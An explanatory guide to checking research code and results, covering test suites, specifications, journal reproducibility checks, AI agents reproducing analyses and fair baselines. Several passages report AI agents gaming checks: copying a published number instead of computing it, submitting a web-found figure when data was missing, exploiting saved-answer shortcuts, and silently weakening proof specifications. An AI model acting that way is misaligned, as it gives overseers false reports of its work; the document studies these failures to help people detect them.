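A formal proof covers every case in its statement. Most research code comes with something weaker, a test suite, which runs the code on chosen inputs and compares the outputs with expected ones. METR's *Research Update* (2025), a study by a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, includes an example with 26 tests for a function that extracts part of a string. Extracting from position 0 to 3 of "hello" should give "hel". An emoji of a family of four should count as one character, although the computer stores it as several.

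Tests like these run quickly, and anyone can rerun them with almost no effort. If they all pass, the code gave the expected output on those inputs. It may still fail on other inputs or break other parts of the program. Research code may also work well but implement a different method from the one in the paper.

### A wrong score that passes every test

In the imagined paper, the model trained on easy problems first scored 64.0%, against 61.2% for the baseline. Suppose the paper defines accuracy as the share of all 1,000 problems that the model solves, and the code computes it like this:

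```python
def accuracy(answers, key):
    graded = [(a, k) for a, k in zip(answers, key) if a is not None]
    return sum(a == k for a, k in graded) / len(graded)
```

Here `answers` holds the model's answers and `key` holds the correct ones. `None` marks a problem for which the model gave no readable answer. The function pairs each answer with the correct one, drops the blanks, and divides the number of correct answers by the number of pairs that remain. It comes with three tests:

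```python
assert accuracy([4, 9], [4, 9]) == 1.0
assert accuracy([5, 8], [4, 9]) == 0.0
assert accuracy([4, 8], [4, 9]) == 0.5
```

All three tests pass, and together they run every line of the function, so a coverage tool would report 100%. But none of them includes a blank.

Now suppose the easy-first model answers 900 of the 1,000 problems and gets 576 right, while the baseline answers 980 and gets 600 right.

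| Model | What the function returns | Accuracy as the paper defines it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Easy problems first | 576 / 900 = 64.0% | 576 / 1,000 = 57.6% |
| Random order | 600 / 980 = 61.2% | 600 / 1,000 = 60.0% |

The paper reports a 2.8-point gain for a method that is actually 2.4 points worse. Running the code again would not expose this, because it would print 64.0 and 61.2 every time. The function doesn't look wrong either, since leaving out blanks is sensible for some purposes.

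In *SciCoQA*, Baumgärtner and Gurevych (2026) collected 92 mismatches of this kind from 72 papers, using complaints on the code-sharing site GitHub and reports by people who had tried to reproduce published work. They left out ordinary bugs and trivial details. In one case, the paper describes a neural network layer that multiplies a signal by one computed number and adds another. The code first squeezes both numbers into the range between 0 and 1, which the paper doesn't mention. As a result, the layer in the code can't amplify a signal or shift it downwards, as the one in the paper can.

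AI systems make this kind of error often. *AI for Auto-Research* (Kong, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a survey, cites a benchmark of 212 tasks in which a model has to implement a new machine-learning method. The best model solved 37.3% of them, though newer models may well do better. In 58.6% of the errors, the code ran but implemented the wrong algorithm or behaviour, so someone who only confirmed that the code ran would have missed them.

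### The order of the checks

A person checking research code can catch many of these errors without reading all of it. It helps to decide what the code should do before reading it, because a checker who has already read how a function treats blanks is less likely to wonder whether it should treat them that way.

1. Check where the tests came from. If one AI system wrote both the code and the tests, a single misunderstanding can end up in both. The version history may show whether somebody changed an expected value after a test failed. Tests from someone who never saw the code are stronger evidence.
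2. Read the tests before the code. They are usually short. The checker lists the kinds of input in the real data, such as blanks, ties and duplicates, and notes which ones no test includes.
3. Add tests for known properties. These are useful when nobody knows the right output in advance. For example, replacing a wrong answer with a blank should leave the score unchanged, because the model has solved the same number of problems. But `accuracy([4, 8], [4, 9])` returns 0.5 and `accuracy([4, None], [4, 9])` returns 1.0, so this one-line test exposes the error.
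4. Compare the code with the written method. The checker starts with whatever produces the main result, which here means the score, the ordering of the problems and the split between training and test data.
5. Read the remaining code, as far as time allows.

An AI system can help write the extra tests, provided it works from the description and not from the code. *CASCADE* (2026) describes a tool that does this for single functions. A language model writes tests from a function's documentation, and the tool runs them on the existing code. If any fail, the model writes a new version of the function from the same documentation, and the tool runs the tests on that version. A test that fails on the old version and passes on the new one suggests that the old code departs from its documentation. If both versions fail, the test may be wrong.

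A checker has to compare the code with the paper in both directions. Someone who looks for the code that matches each sentence of the method will find steps that are missing or different, but can easily miss an extra step in the code, like the squeezing in the neural network layer, because no sentence describes it. In *Dude*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built a system in which some AI agents start from the paper and others from the code. It found 80.4% of the SciCoQA mismatches, compared with 58.7% for a single agent using the same model, GPT-5.4. Baumgärtner and Gurevych had found that the best of 22 models, working alone, detected only 46.7%.

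Liu and colleagues also ran their system on 20 recent conference papers they had selected. It reported 48 mismatches, of which 45 were valid. A person would have had to check two or three reported mismatches per paper, which is little work for what the system finds. But it missed about a fifth of the known mismatches in SciCoQA, so if it reports none, the code and paper may still disagree. Liu and colleagues want people to make the final judgement.

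Reading all the code comes last because it takes a long time. The median codebase in SciCoQA has 39,272 tokens, the chunks of text that a language model processes. If we assume ten tokens per line and a reading speed of 300 lines an hour, a person would need about 13 hours to read it.

### What maintainers found in patches that passed

The best evidence on what tests miss comes from ordinary software. When the maintainers of an open-source project decide whether to merge a patch (a proposed change) into the shared code, they look at much more than the test results.

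In a 2025 study, METR had an agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt 18 real tasks from two large projects. The projects' developers had written tests that the agent couldn't see, and 38% of its attempts passed them. METR's staff, not the maintainers, then reviewed 15 of the patches by hand. Four of the 15 had passed every test, but none was fit to merge without changes.

| Fault | Among the 4 patches that passed the tests |
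| --- | --- |
| Core function missing or wrong | 1 |
| Too few tests of its own | 4 |
| Poor or missing documentation | 3 |
| Formatting or similar problems | 3 |
| Other problems of code quality | 2 |

The staff estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to get one of these four patches ready to merge, and at least 15 minutes for any of them. Across all 15 patches, the average was 42 minutes. The original developers took 1.3 hours on average to do the tasks from scratch, so patches that passed the tests still needed about a third of that work. METR calls the estimates very rough, and four patches is a tiny sample.

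METR's *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) was a later and larger study, with real maintainers as reviewers. It used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems from 12 Python projects, in which tests decide whether a patch counts as a solution. Four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 patches by five AI models, covering 95 of the problems. Most of the patches had passed the tests. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or an AI had written each one.

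The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests, even after METR adjusted for the maintainers' own inconsistency. METR measured that inconsistency by including 47 human patches that the projects had merged years earlier. The maintainers accepted only 68% of those, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. After this adjustment, the share of problems solved was 24.2 percentage points lower when judged by the maintainers than by the tests. The gap ranged from about 18 points for scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, to 43 for pytest, a testing tool.

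Claude Sonnet 4.5 also looked less capable when maintainers judged its code. When passing the tests counted as success, it could solve half of the problems that take a person about 50 minutes. METR calculates that when maintainers judged the code, it reached that success rate only on problems that take about 8 minutes. Both figures involve some extrapolation, but METR is confident that the difference between them is large.

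Some of the rejections would matter little to a reader of a research paper. Maintainers rejected some patches because the code was wordy or ignored the project's conventions, but a clumsy script can still compute the right number. Other patches didn't solve the problem or broke code elsewhere, and these faults could easily change a published result. The rejection rate of one half is therefore too high an estimate of how much tested research code is wrong. But maintainers don't check whether code matches a paper, so they would miss some errors that matter in research.

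The study has other limits. The models had no chance to revise their patches after feedback, as a human developer would, and the newest model dates from 2025. The maintainers worked without the automatic checks they normally have. METR asked them to record how long each review took but didn't publish the times, which would have been the most direct measure of the effort this kind of check takes.

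### Tests that fail correct code

A failed test doesn't prove that the code is wrong. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports the company's audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. OpenAI chose tasks that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts, and at least six software engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in the tests or the task description in 59.4% of the audited tasks.

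In 35.5% of the audited tasks, a solution could pass the tests only if it was written in one particular way. One task is to improve a tool that draws diagrams of Python code. Its tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which isn't in the task description, so a correct solution that uses any other name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests covered work that wasn't in the description. For example, a task from the algebra library SymPy describes one bug, but its tests cover three.

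The 59.4% applies only to tasks that a strong model kept failing, where faulty tests would tend to be more common. OpenAI did not audit the benchmark's other 362 tasks. The faulty tests it found affect 82 tasks, or about 16% of the benchmark. METR's maintainers reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests on 27 problems and found valid patches for only one of those problems. The two results are compatible, because a faulty test rejects a correct patch only if the patch violates the test's hidden requirement. METR's sample was also small and not random.

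OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and then audited it too. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as possibly faulty. AI agents examined the flagged tasks, and a researcher, who made the final decision, judged 200 to be broken (27.4% of the benchmark). Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task, and by their count 249 were broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark was broken and withdrew its recommendation.

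Some of these tests were too lenient, so an incomplete solution could pass. The engineers named this as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, while the review by AI agents found it in only 4.1%. The difference may be because nobody has a reason to investigate a pass, whereas overly strict tests result in failed attempts that people can see.

OpenAI sells models that these benchmarks rank, so it is more convenient for the company if failures come from faulty tests than from its models. However, OpenAI had assembled SWE-bench Verified, so the first audit also exposed the company's own mistakes. The published examples are specific enough for outsiders to check.

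The audits also show roughly how much work it takes to make tests trustworthy. To build SWE-bench Verified, three experts reviewed each of 1,699 candidate problems, for a total of 5,097 reviews. The two audits added at least 828 and 1,430 more. If each review took 15 minutes, which is an assumption and probably low, the total would be more than 1,800 hours. Someone writing a single research paper can't spend that long on its tests, so when a test fails, a checker should first find out whether the paper requires what the test checks for.

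### Proving the code correct

Instead of testing more inputs, a programmer can prove that the code is right for all of them. In Dafny, a programming language made for this, the programmer writes a specification alongside the code, stating what must be true of the inputs and what will then be true of the output. A program then checks that the code meets the specification for every permitted input, much as Lean checks a theorem.

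A specification for the imagined paper's function could require the result to equal the number of correct answers divided by the length of `key`. Nobody could then prove that the existing code meets the specification, because the function divides by a smaller number whenever there are blanks. But if an AI system wrote the specification by looking at the code, it might require division by the number of answered problems, and the proof would succeed even though the score was wrong.

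As in mathematics, AI has made these proofs much faster to write. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) reports that seL4, the core of an operating system, needed about 20 person-years of proof work. The essay's author, who works on a verified compiler, had Claude Opus 4.6 prove one of the compiler's steps correct. The 7,800-line proof took about 96 hours, while a comparable proof by hand had taken several months. The conditions were favourable, since the model could adapt a proof technique the author had already published, and the author stepped in when it got stuck. The essay also reports that a Microsoft team used language models to verify about 50 textbook algorithms within weeks.

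The work needed for such a proof is easier to judge when divided by the work of writing the program and giving it basic tests. If writing seL4 took about 4 person-years, its ratio was 5. For AI systems, people can count tokens instead of years. A program that took 100 tokens to write and 1,000 to prove correct has a ratio of 10. At least one proof engineer has asked AI researchers to publish this ratio, but researchers rarely log the tokens for code and proof separately.

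The ratio helps to decide which code is worth proving. A scoring function that hundreds of papers will use is a good candidate even at a ratio of 10, but a script that a researcher rewrites every week is not, because each change to the code may require repairing the proof. The ratio leaves out the work of making sure that the specification is right, which AI has reduced much less.

Specifications can be long. *From Natural Language to Verified Code* (2026) points out that even a simple quadratic formula function can need more lines of annotation than of code. AI systems can draft specifications, and *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that this moves human effort from writing them to checking that they match what people meant.

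That review is easy to get wrong. *AxDafny* (2026) turned 250 programming-competition problems into Dafny specifications with a model's help, and researchers then reviewed them by hand. When a language model compared the specifications with the original problems, it flagged 14 (5.6%) as mismatches that needed fixing. One early draft required the program to choose a set of objects but didn't forbid choosing the same object twice, so a program could satisfy the specification with an answer that the competition would reject.

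The AI system that writes the proof can also change the specification. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* warns that models sometimes silently weaken a statement to make it easier to prove. A checker can catch this in seconds by comparing the final specification with an approved copy, as Comparator does for theorems.

Even an accurate specification may exclude inputs that matter. *LLM-Assisted Verification in Dafny* (2026) presents 37 verified algorithms, including one that finds the outer boundary of a set of points. Its proof assumes that the points are in general position. For points on a flat surface, this rules out arrangements such as three points in a line, so measurements on a regular grid violate the assumption. Users who hear only that the algorithm is "verified" probably won't know about this restriction unless they read the specification.

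### Reporting a check of code

None of these studies timed the whole five-step procedure, so the hours given for it below are a guess. They assume a checker who knows the field and a repository of about 4,000 lines. The times for specifications come from CLEVER, a benchmark of small programs in Lean, where people took about 25 minutes to write a specification and a colleague took about 15 minutes to review it. Specifications for larger programs would take longer.

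| Check | Expert time | Machine time | What a pass establishes | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Run the existing tests | A few minutes, if the code installs cleanly | Usually seconds or minutes | The code gives the expected outputs on the tested inputs | All other inputs, and whether the expected outputs are right |
| Steps 1 to 4 of the procedure | Perhaps three to six hours | Minutes, plus any AI comparison of code and paper | The code behind the main result matches the written method, as far as the checker looked | Errors in unread code, and whether the method is a good one |
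| All five steps | Perhaps two days | The same | The same, for the whole repository | Errors that the reader overlooked, and whether the method is a good one |
| Prove the code against a specification | About 40 minutes per small function to write and review the specification, plus any help the AI system needs | Hours or days to find a long proof, much less to check it | The code meets the specification for every permitted input | Whether the specification matches the paper, and what happens on excluded inputs |

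## Re-running an analysis to confirm its numbers

Code that matches the written method may not have produced the published table. The author may have changed a setting after the last run, switched to a newer data file or copied a number wrongly. To find out, a checker has to try to reproduce the numbers from the released code and data. Some journals in economics and political science have done this routinely for years, so there are figures for the resources it requires.

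### From the author's files to a matching table

The work has five steps. The first four are quick if the author has packaged the files well.

1. Obtain the data and code. This takes minutes if both are in a public archive. If the data are confidential, the checker may have to apply for access, and if a file is missing, the checker has to write to the author and wait.
2. Rebuild the software environment. Research code often depends on dozens of packages, and a newer version of one of them can give a different answer or stop the code from running. An author can supply a container, which bundles all the software in the right versions, so that the checker needs only a command or two. Without one, the checker may have to find the right versions by trial and error.
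3. Run the code. The checker first moves any saved results out of the way, because a script may load an old table instead of computing a new one. A good package has one master script. A bad one has twelve scripts in no stated order, with file paths that exist only on the author's computer.
4. Compare every reported number with the new output. This is quick if the author has listed which program produces which table. The checker should decide beforehand how large a difference still counts as a match.
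5. Trace each mismatch. The cause may be a typing error, a different version of the data, a change in the software, randomness or a real mistake in the analysis. A missing minus sign takes a minute to explain, but a changed data file can take days.

The American Economic Association (AEA), which publishes several leading economics journals, has a Data Editor who oversees these checks before publication. The AEA Data Editor's *Preparing your files for verification* tells authors to write a README, a guide to the package, with instructions for the checker and a list of the tables and the programs that produce them. Sometimes a third party does the check, for instance because they already have access to confidential data. Under the AEA's *Policy and Protocol on Third-Party Verifications*, they must rely only on the README and may not get code or instructions from the author. This slows the check,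 but later readers will also have only the README to guide them.

A second round can be much shorter. The Labor Dynamics Institute at Cornell University runs the lab that does the AEA's checks. According to its *Revision reports after author resubmission*, the checker will probably have to run the code again if the first report required changes to the code, the steps or the findings. If it required only better data citations or a clearer README, the checker usually doesn't need to.

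### What journals spend

The *American Journal of Political Science* (AJPS) sends accepted papers to the Odum Institute, a social science centre at the University of North Carolina. In the policy's early years, Inside Higher Ed reported an average of 8 person-hours per manuscript for re-running the analyses and preparing the materials for public release. The median time to the first report was 20 days, and the whole process added a median of 53 days to publication. Science Editor (2019) gives a similar average delay of 50 to 65 days. Much of the delay is spent waiting for authors to revise their files.

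In AJPS's *Passing Verification with Flying Colors* (2019), the editors write that most papers do not pass verification in the first round. By then, authors had known for nearly five years that their papers would be checked.

The AEA's checks cover more papers. According to the AEA Data Editor's *Impacts of AEA data editing*, the lab has received about 2,791 manuscripts since 2019 and written 4,470 reports on them, or 1.6 per manuscript. A second round is common, but most papers need no more than two rounds. These totals don't show how many papers pass on the first attempt, because they include conference papers that get only a cursory check and manuscripts still in progress.

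Undergraduates do almost all of this work, after about 20 hours of training. The lab has trained 201 of them, so the students' training time alone comes to nearly an hour and a half per manuscript. Re-running a well-documented analysis doesn't require a specialist in its subject, but the work has to be supervised, and someone senior has to handle the difficult cases.

The AEA's data editing costs about $750 per article, and the average across ten top economics journals is about $365 per study, according to figures from earlier work collected in *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams in Assessing Research* (Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues, 2026). The AEA would therefore spend about $300,000 a year for about 400 articles. Its Data Editor expects cuts to this budget.

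Mundane faults often hold up a check. For *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*, Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues (2026) collected the published data and code of 54 papers and changed nothing in the files except to remove names. The packages often had missing software, paths to folders on the author's machine and incomplete descriptions of the computing environment. These faults don't make a result wrong, but each can stop the code from running until somebody fixes it.

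### People with and without ChatGPT

In 2024 Brodeur and colleagues ran seven events called the AI Replication Games. They randomly assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams, usually of three, and gave each team a published social science paper with its data and code. The teams had seven hours to reproduce a few selected results, look for coding errors and propose two further tests of the findings. The organisers had already reproduced the selected results with only minor adjustments, such as changing file paths.

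Human-only teams could not use AI. AI-assisted teams could use ChatGPT however they liked. AI-led teams had to work through ChatGPT and were not supposed to read the paper, code or data themselves.

| | Human-only | AI-assisted | AI-led |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Teams that reproduced the results | 94% | 91% | 37% |
| Average minutes to do so | 82 | 93 | 180 |
| Major errors found per team | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
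| Minor errors found per team | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.69 |

Human-only teams found more than twice as many major errors as AI-assisted teams, although both groups reproduced the results about equally often. A major error is one that could affect a paper's claims, such as a fault in how the code defines a main variable. The differences in the number of minor errors found were small enough to be due to chance.

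Brodeur and colleagues also sorted the errors by where they occurred. AI-led teams found significantly fewer mistakes in the statistical analysis than human-only teams, and significantly fewer transcription errors, such as a coefficient of −0.034 printed as 0.034. They also seemed to find fewer mistakes in data preparation, but that difference could be due to chance. AI-assisted teams fell furthest behind human-only teams in the statistical analysis, though the evidence for that gap was weaker. These mistakes are often mismatches between the code and the article, so finding them requires understanding both. People who have an AI assistant do the reading may never develop that understanding, though the experiment doesn't show that this is why they found fewer mistakes.

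Human-only teams averaged 2.8 people, so 82 minutes comes to at most about 3.8 person-hours. That is under half the AJPS figure, but the teams had to match only a few numbers and didn't prepare anything for publication.

The results for AI-led teams are now mainly of historical interest because those teams used GPT-4 and GPT-4o in a chat window, and people had to copy files and error messages back and forth. Newer agents install software, run code and read the error messages themselves.

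### What agents can do now

In CORE-Bench, a 2024 benchmark, an AI agent receives a paper's code, data and README and has to run the code to answer questions, such as which group of patients in a study had the highest median value of a heart measurement. The best agent in 2024 scored 19% on the hardest version, according to Alizadeh and colleagues. In the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), an agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 35.6% on 45 CORE-Bench papers and cost $73 to run, or about $1.60 per paper.

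By June 2026 the benchmark was too easy to separate the best agents. Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues report in *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) that one agent using Claude Opus 4.6 answered all 39 tasks in a corrected version, and several others missed only one. Part of the rise in scores since 2024 comes from the corrections. The original had errors in 15 tasks, such as wrong answer keys, and shortcuts in another 20. Some shortcuts let an agent read the answer from a saved file without running anything, so human checkers also have good reason to move saved results before re-running an analysis.

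Alizadeh and colleagues set a different test, with 221 tasks from their 54 papers. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, got 93.4% of the tasks right, but it got every task right for only 78.0% of the papers. That is close to the 76% (0.934⁴) one would expect if each paper had four tasks and errors were independent.

The paper-level figure is more useful to a journal. Nearly all the results in this benchmark were known to reproduce, so the agent caused most of the mismatches. If the AEA gave the agent 400 similar papers a year, about 88 would have at least one mismatch, and a person would have to find out whether the agent or the author was wrong. A full check also covers more than four numbers per paper. In *Scaling Reproducibility*, Xu and Yang (2026) built an AI-assisted workflow that runs a paper's code and compares the output with the estimates in its regression tables. They applied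 it to a sample of 384 political science studies.

OpenAI's agent Codex, using the model GPT-5.3-Codex, got 97.4% on the corrected CORE-Bench but only 62.1% on Alizadeh and colleagues' tasks. Packaging probably explains part of the gap. CORE-Bench takes its papers from Code Ocean, a service that stores code in a standard form that others can run. Alizadeh and colleagues took packages from several archives as they were and did not let the agents search the web. Codex gave no answer for 17.8% of these tasks, often because it could not install a missing package or repair a file path. Good packaging therefore seems to make a paper easier to check for both agents and people.

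#### Keeping the answer from the checker

An AI agent given the expected number can report it without computing it. In ten of Alizadeh and colleagues' tasks, missing data or code made the result impossible to reproduce, and the right answer was to say so. Claude Code did this every time when it had only the data and code. When it also had the published paper, its accuracy on these tasks fell to 63.3%, because it tended to copy the number from the text. Ten tasks is a small sample, but copying the number defeats the purpose of the check. The paper helped with ordinary tasks, and Claude Code's overall accuracy rose by about a percentage point.

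In CORE-Bench, one agent found its data folder empty because of broken links. Instead of repairing them, it searched the web for the paper's results and submitted a figure that turned out to be from a different experiment. It is safer to give the agent the code and data but not the results, and have a separate program compare its output with the paper.

An agent's confidence is little help in deciding which papers a person needs to check. Nadgir and colleagues asked several agents how sure they were of their answers. The agents were right 93% of the time but gave an average confidence of only 32%, and their confidence was hardly better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones.

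#### How much time people save

Nadgir and colleagues also timed five evaluators with master's degrees in data science as they tried to reproduce one result from each of 20 papers in machine learning and social science. The evaluators did 25 sessions by hand and 25 with the agent Codex, with a limit of three hours per session. The manual sessions lasted 2.11 times as long. Five manual sessions reached the time limit and no Codex sessions did, so the real difference is probably larger.

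In 19 of the 25 sessions with an agent, the agent did everything after the evaluator started it. An evaluator who did not have to watch could have spent much of that time on other work, so agents may save more human attention than elapsed time. However, the evaluators were co-authors on the study and knew when they were using AI. The study also had no independent answer key, so it measured how quickly people finished but not whether they got the right result. Nadgir and colleagues left out papers that needed 45 minutes or more of computing, which excludes a great deal of machine learning research.

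### Why machine-learning results rarely match exactly

Alizadeh and colleagues kept a reproducible result only if three manual runs gave identical output. Many machine-learning papers would fail that test even if nothing was wrong with them.

A model starts training from random values, and the training examples usually arrive in random order. A seed is the number that starts the random number generator, and the same seed gives the same sequence of random choices. If the five seeds behind the imagined paper's 64.0% are unpublished, a checker has to use new ones and will get a somewhat different average.

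The same seeds may not be enough either, because computers round numbers, and the order of an addition can change the last digit:

```python
(0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3   # 0.6000000000000001
0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3)   # 0.6
```

A graphics processor (GPU) adds thousands of numbers in parallel. The order can depend on the chip and the software version, and can even vary between runs, which can slightly change the sum. Each training step builds on the last, so a tiny difference can grow until the finished model answers some test problems differently. On the imagined benchmark of 1,000 problems, a net change of three correct answers moves the score by 0.3 points. Programmers can often force a fixed order, which usually slows training, but a different chip may still give a different result.

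A checker therefore needs a range instead of an exact number. CORE-Bench uses a 95% prediction interval, the range that should contain a new result 95% of the time if nothing has changed. Suppose the five runs of the imagined method averaged 64.0 with a standard deviation of 1.2 points. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the interval for the average of k new runs is

64.0 ± 2.78 × 1.2 × √(1/5 + 1/k)

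where 2.78 is the standard multiplier for an estimate from five runs. For one new run, the interval goes from 60.4 to 67.6. For the average of five, it goes from 61.9 to 66.1. A checker who retrained the model once and got 61.2, the baseline's score, would have to count that as a match. One extra run is therefore a weak check (and the same spread could account for some of the claimed gain).

Sometimes a checker cannot repeat the work at all because a company has withdrawn the model or never released it. Suppose the author had used a commercial model to sort the training problems from easy to hard, and the company later retired that model. If the author saved the sorted list, a checker could still train on it and test every later step. Without the list, the checker could not repeat the experiment.

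#### Compute cost beside human time

Other experiments could be repeated, but doing so is too expensive. The times and prices below are illustrative and assume a well-packaged paper. The weekend of retraining for the imagined paper's ten runs takes 48 GPU-hours, which costs $120 at $2.50 an hour. Suppose another paper makes the same claim about a model 30 times larger, trained on 30 times as much data. Training compute grows roughly in proportion to both, so the ten runs need about 900 times as much, or 43,200 GPU-hours. At the same hourly price, they would cost about $108,000.

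| Check | Expert time | Compute for the small model | Compute for the large model | What a match establishes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recompute the averages from the logs | 10 minutes | Almost none | Almost none | The table agrees with the logs |
| Run the ten saved models on the test problems | 1 hour | 2 GPU-hours, $5 | 60 GPU-hours, $150 | The saved models score what the paper reports |
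| Retrain one model for each method | 2 hours | 9.6 GPU-hours, $24 | 8,640 GPU-hours, $21,600 | One new run of each method falls within a wide expected range |
| Retrain all ten models | 2 hours | 48 GPU-hours, $120 | 43,200 GPU-hours, $108,000 | The code and data yield the reported averages, within a narrower range |

If an expert costs $80 an hour, two hours cost $160, which is more than the computing costs for the small model. Six extra hours caused by bad packaging would add $480, four times the price of the computing. For the large model, packaging hardly affects the total, and the full check costs 144 times what the AEA spends on an average article.

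Running the saved models is the best-value check for the large paper. If the author has released the models, this check would expose an invented score for $150 and an hour's work. But it would not show how the author trained them. The scores would still match the reported ones if the author had given the easy-first models extra training.

### The same wrong number twice

A match shows that the released code and data produce the reported numbers, which rules out an invented score. It also shows that the materials are complete enough for somebody else to use. It doesn't show that the analysis is right, because re-running a wrong analysis reproduces its errors, as with the scoring function that left out blank answers.

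At each event in the AI Replication Games, two of the papers had coding errors known to the organisers, who had still been able to reproduce the selected results. Across all three groups, about 74% of teams reproduced their results, but the average team missed about 85% of the known errors. The teams had most of a day and instructions to look for mistakes, so a checker who only runs the code and compares the tables would probably miss even more.

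A number can also depend on a choice that other researchers could reasonably make differently, such as which people to leave out of the sample. In a separate project, published in *Nature* in April 2026, teams reproduced published claims and then varied the analysis (Brodeur 2026). The papers came from journals that require authors to share data and code. More than 85% of the claims were computationally reproducible, but only 72% of the statistically significant estimates stayed significant and in the same direction when the teams changed the analysis. The median effect was 99% of the published size, so the failures came from a minority of fragile results. More experienced teams found less robustness, perhaps because they knew better where to look.

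## Checking that a comparison with earlier methods is fair

A checker who reruns the imagined paper's code and gets 64.0 and 61.2 again knows that the numbers are real, but the gap between them may come from how the AI system treated the baseline. Nearly every machine-learning method has hyperparameters, settings that somebody chooses before training starts. One of the most important is the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the model. If the AI system tried twenty learning rates for its own method but only one for the baseline, the gap would reappear on every rerun, even if the two methods were equally good.

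### Ways a baseline ends up too weak

This rarely takes bad intent. Authors know their own method best and have every reason to keep improving it, while the baseline only has to run. The common faults are:

- Less tuning. LoRA is a cheap way to adapt a language model by training small matrices added to it, and researchers have proposed many variants. In *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026), one variant beat ordinary LoRA by 11 points on school mathematics at a very low learning rate. Gains like this often disappeared once every method could use its best rate.
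- Unequal compute or data. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (2026) covers 26 studies that claim to have improved the process by which an AI system improves itself. Only four compared the old and new processes from the same starting point and on the same budget.
- An outdated or naive opponent. *AutoTuneBench* (2026) describes a program for graphics processors that an AI agent had tuned. It ran 10.6 times as fast as the crude version the agent started from, but only 2.03 times as fast as a reasonable baseline.
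- A favourable metric. *The Resolution Hypothesis* (2026) examines methods in which AI agents gradually rewrite their own instructions. Adding one sentence to the instructions could reproduce the largest reported gains, because the scoring rewarded a single habit on most tasks. The gains vanished under repaired scoring, which in some cases meant judging answers by their meaning instead of their exact form.
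- Too few seeds. With one training run per method, the winner may just have had a lucky start.
- A baseline score below the one its own authors reported. This is often a symptom of another fault, such as a bug or a badly worded prompt.

### How common weak baselines are

The most thorough count comes from physics. Partial differential equations describe things like air flowing over a wing, and scientists have spent decades writing efficient programs to solve them. McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, found 76 papers that claimed to beat such a program on fluid-related equations, and judged that 60 of them (79%) had used a weak baseline.

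They applied two rules. The first was to compare methods at either equal accuracy or equal running time, since a standard solver can also run faster if it is allowed to be less accurate. Without this rule, a method could appear many times faster than the same method run at higher accuracy. The second was to compare against an efficient solver for the equation in question.

McGreivy and Hakim then redid ten of the results with stronger baselines, and the standard solver did better in seven. In one, a machine-learning method reported as 12 times faster was 35 to 500 times slower. In another, a thousandfold speed-up shrank to sevenfold, still a substantial gain. Papers with fair baselines tended to report smaller improvements, so a very large improvement is a reason to check the baseline.

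The 79% figure applies to one field and to papers available by April 2023. It rests on the judgement of two specialists, though they gave papers the benefit of the doubt when unsure. Newer work suggests the problem is wider. Ellington, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Construction of Strong Simple Baselines*, took 36 prediction tasks from studies in *Nature*, *Science* and *Cell*-family journals and had a language model build simple baselines for each. In 12 studies, the typical simple baseline matched or beat the published deep-learning model. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026) reports a similar pattern for systems that search for discoveries by repeatedly rewriting programs, so even when such a system makes a real discovery, a much simpler search might have found it too.

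### Four checks, cheapest first

The expert times below are estimates for the imagined paper and assume a checker who knows the field.

| Check | What it needs | Expert time | What a pass establishes | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Compare the baseline's score with published ones | The paper and earlier papers | Up to an hour | The baseline did about as well here as elsewhere | Whether anyone has ever tuned it properly |
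| 2. Compare tuning, compute and data | The paper and its appendix, sometimes the configuration files | One or two hours | Both methods had similar opportunities, if the description is accurate | Whether the search covered good settings for each |
| 3. Compare the gain with the variation across seeds | The paper, if it reports the variation; otherwise logs or new runs | Under an hour with the figures to hand | Luck is an unlikely explanation for the gap | Any consistent disadvantage to the baseline |
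| 4. Retune the baseline and run it again | Code, data and computing time | About six hours | The gain survives against a strong baseline in this setting | Other models, sizes and tasks |

A checker can always do the first check from published papers, but the second and third depend on what the author reported. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) audits papers that used a language model to score outputs and finds that only 19.8% stated whether the evaluation had been repeated. When the information is missing, asking the author takes a few minutes, and a reviewer can reasonably refuse to accept the claim without it.

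### What the paper alone can expose

Chandak, Goel and Prabhu used the first check on seven widely shared papers about reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and a program rewards some of its answers. They compared each paper's score for the model before training with official scores or scores from a standardised evaluation. Most of the papers reported a starting score that was far too low. In quite a few, the trained model scored lower than the untrained model did when evaluated properly.

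One of the seven papers reported that training with even random rewards raised a model's score on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, by 21.4 points from about 49%. An independent evaluation had scored the same model, without that training, at 64.3%. Measured from that higher baseline, the gain is only about 6 points.

However, that subtraction mixes two evaluations. If the better evaluation would also have raised the trained model's score by 15 points, the original gain would be unchanged. Checking this requires testing both models under the same conditions, which is difficult if the authors have not released the trained one. A low baseline score therefore makes the evidence for the method weak without showing that the method fails.

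The checker also has to find a comparable score. This model's developers reported 55.4%, which seems to support the lower starting score, but they measured it on the full MATH collection rather than the 500-problem set. Small differences between published scores usually mean little.

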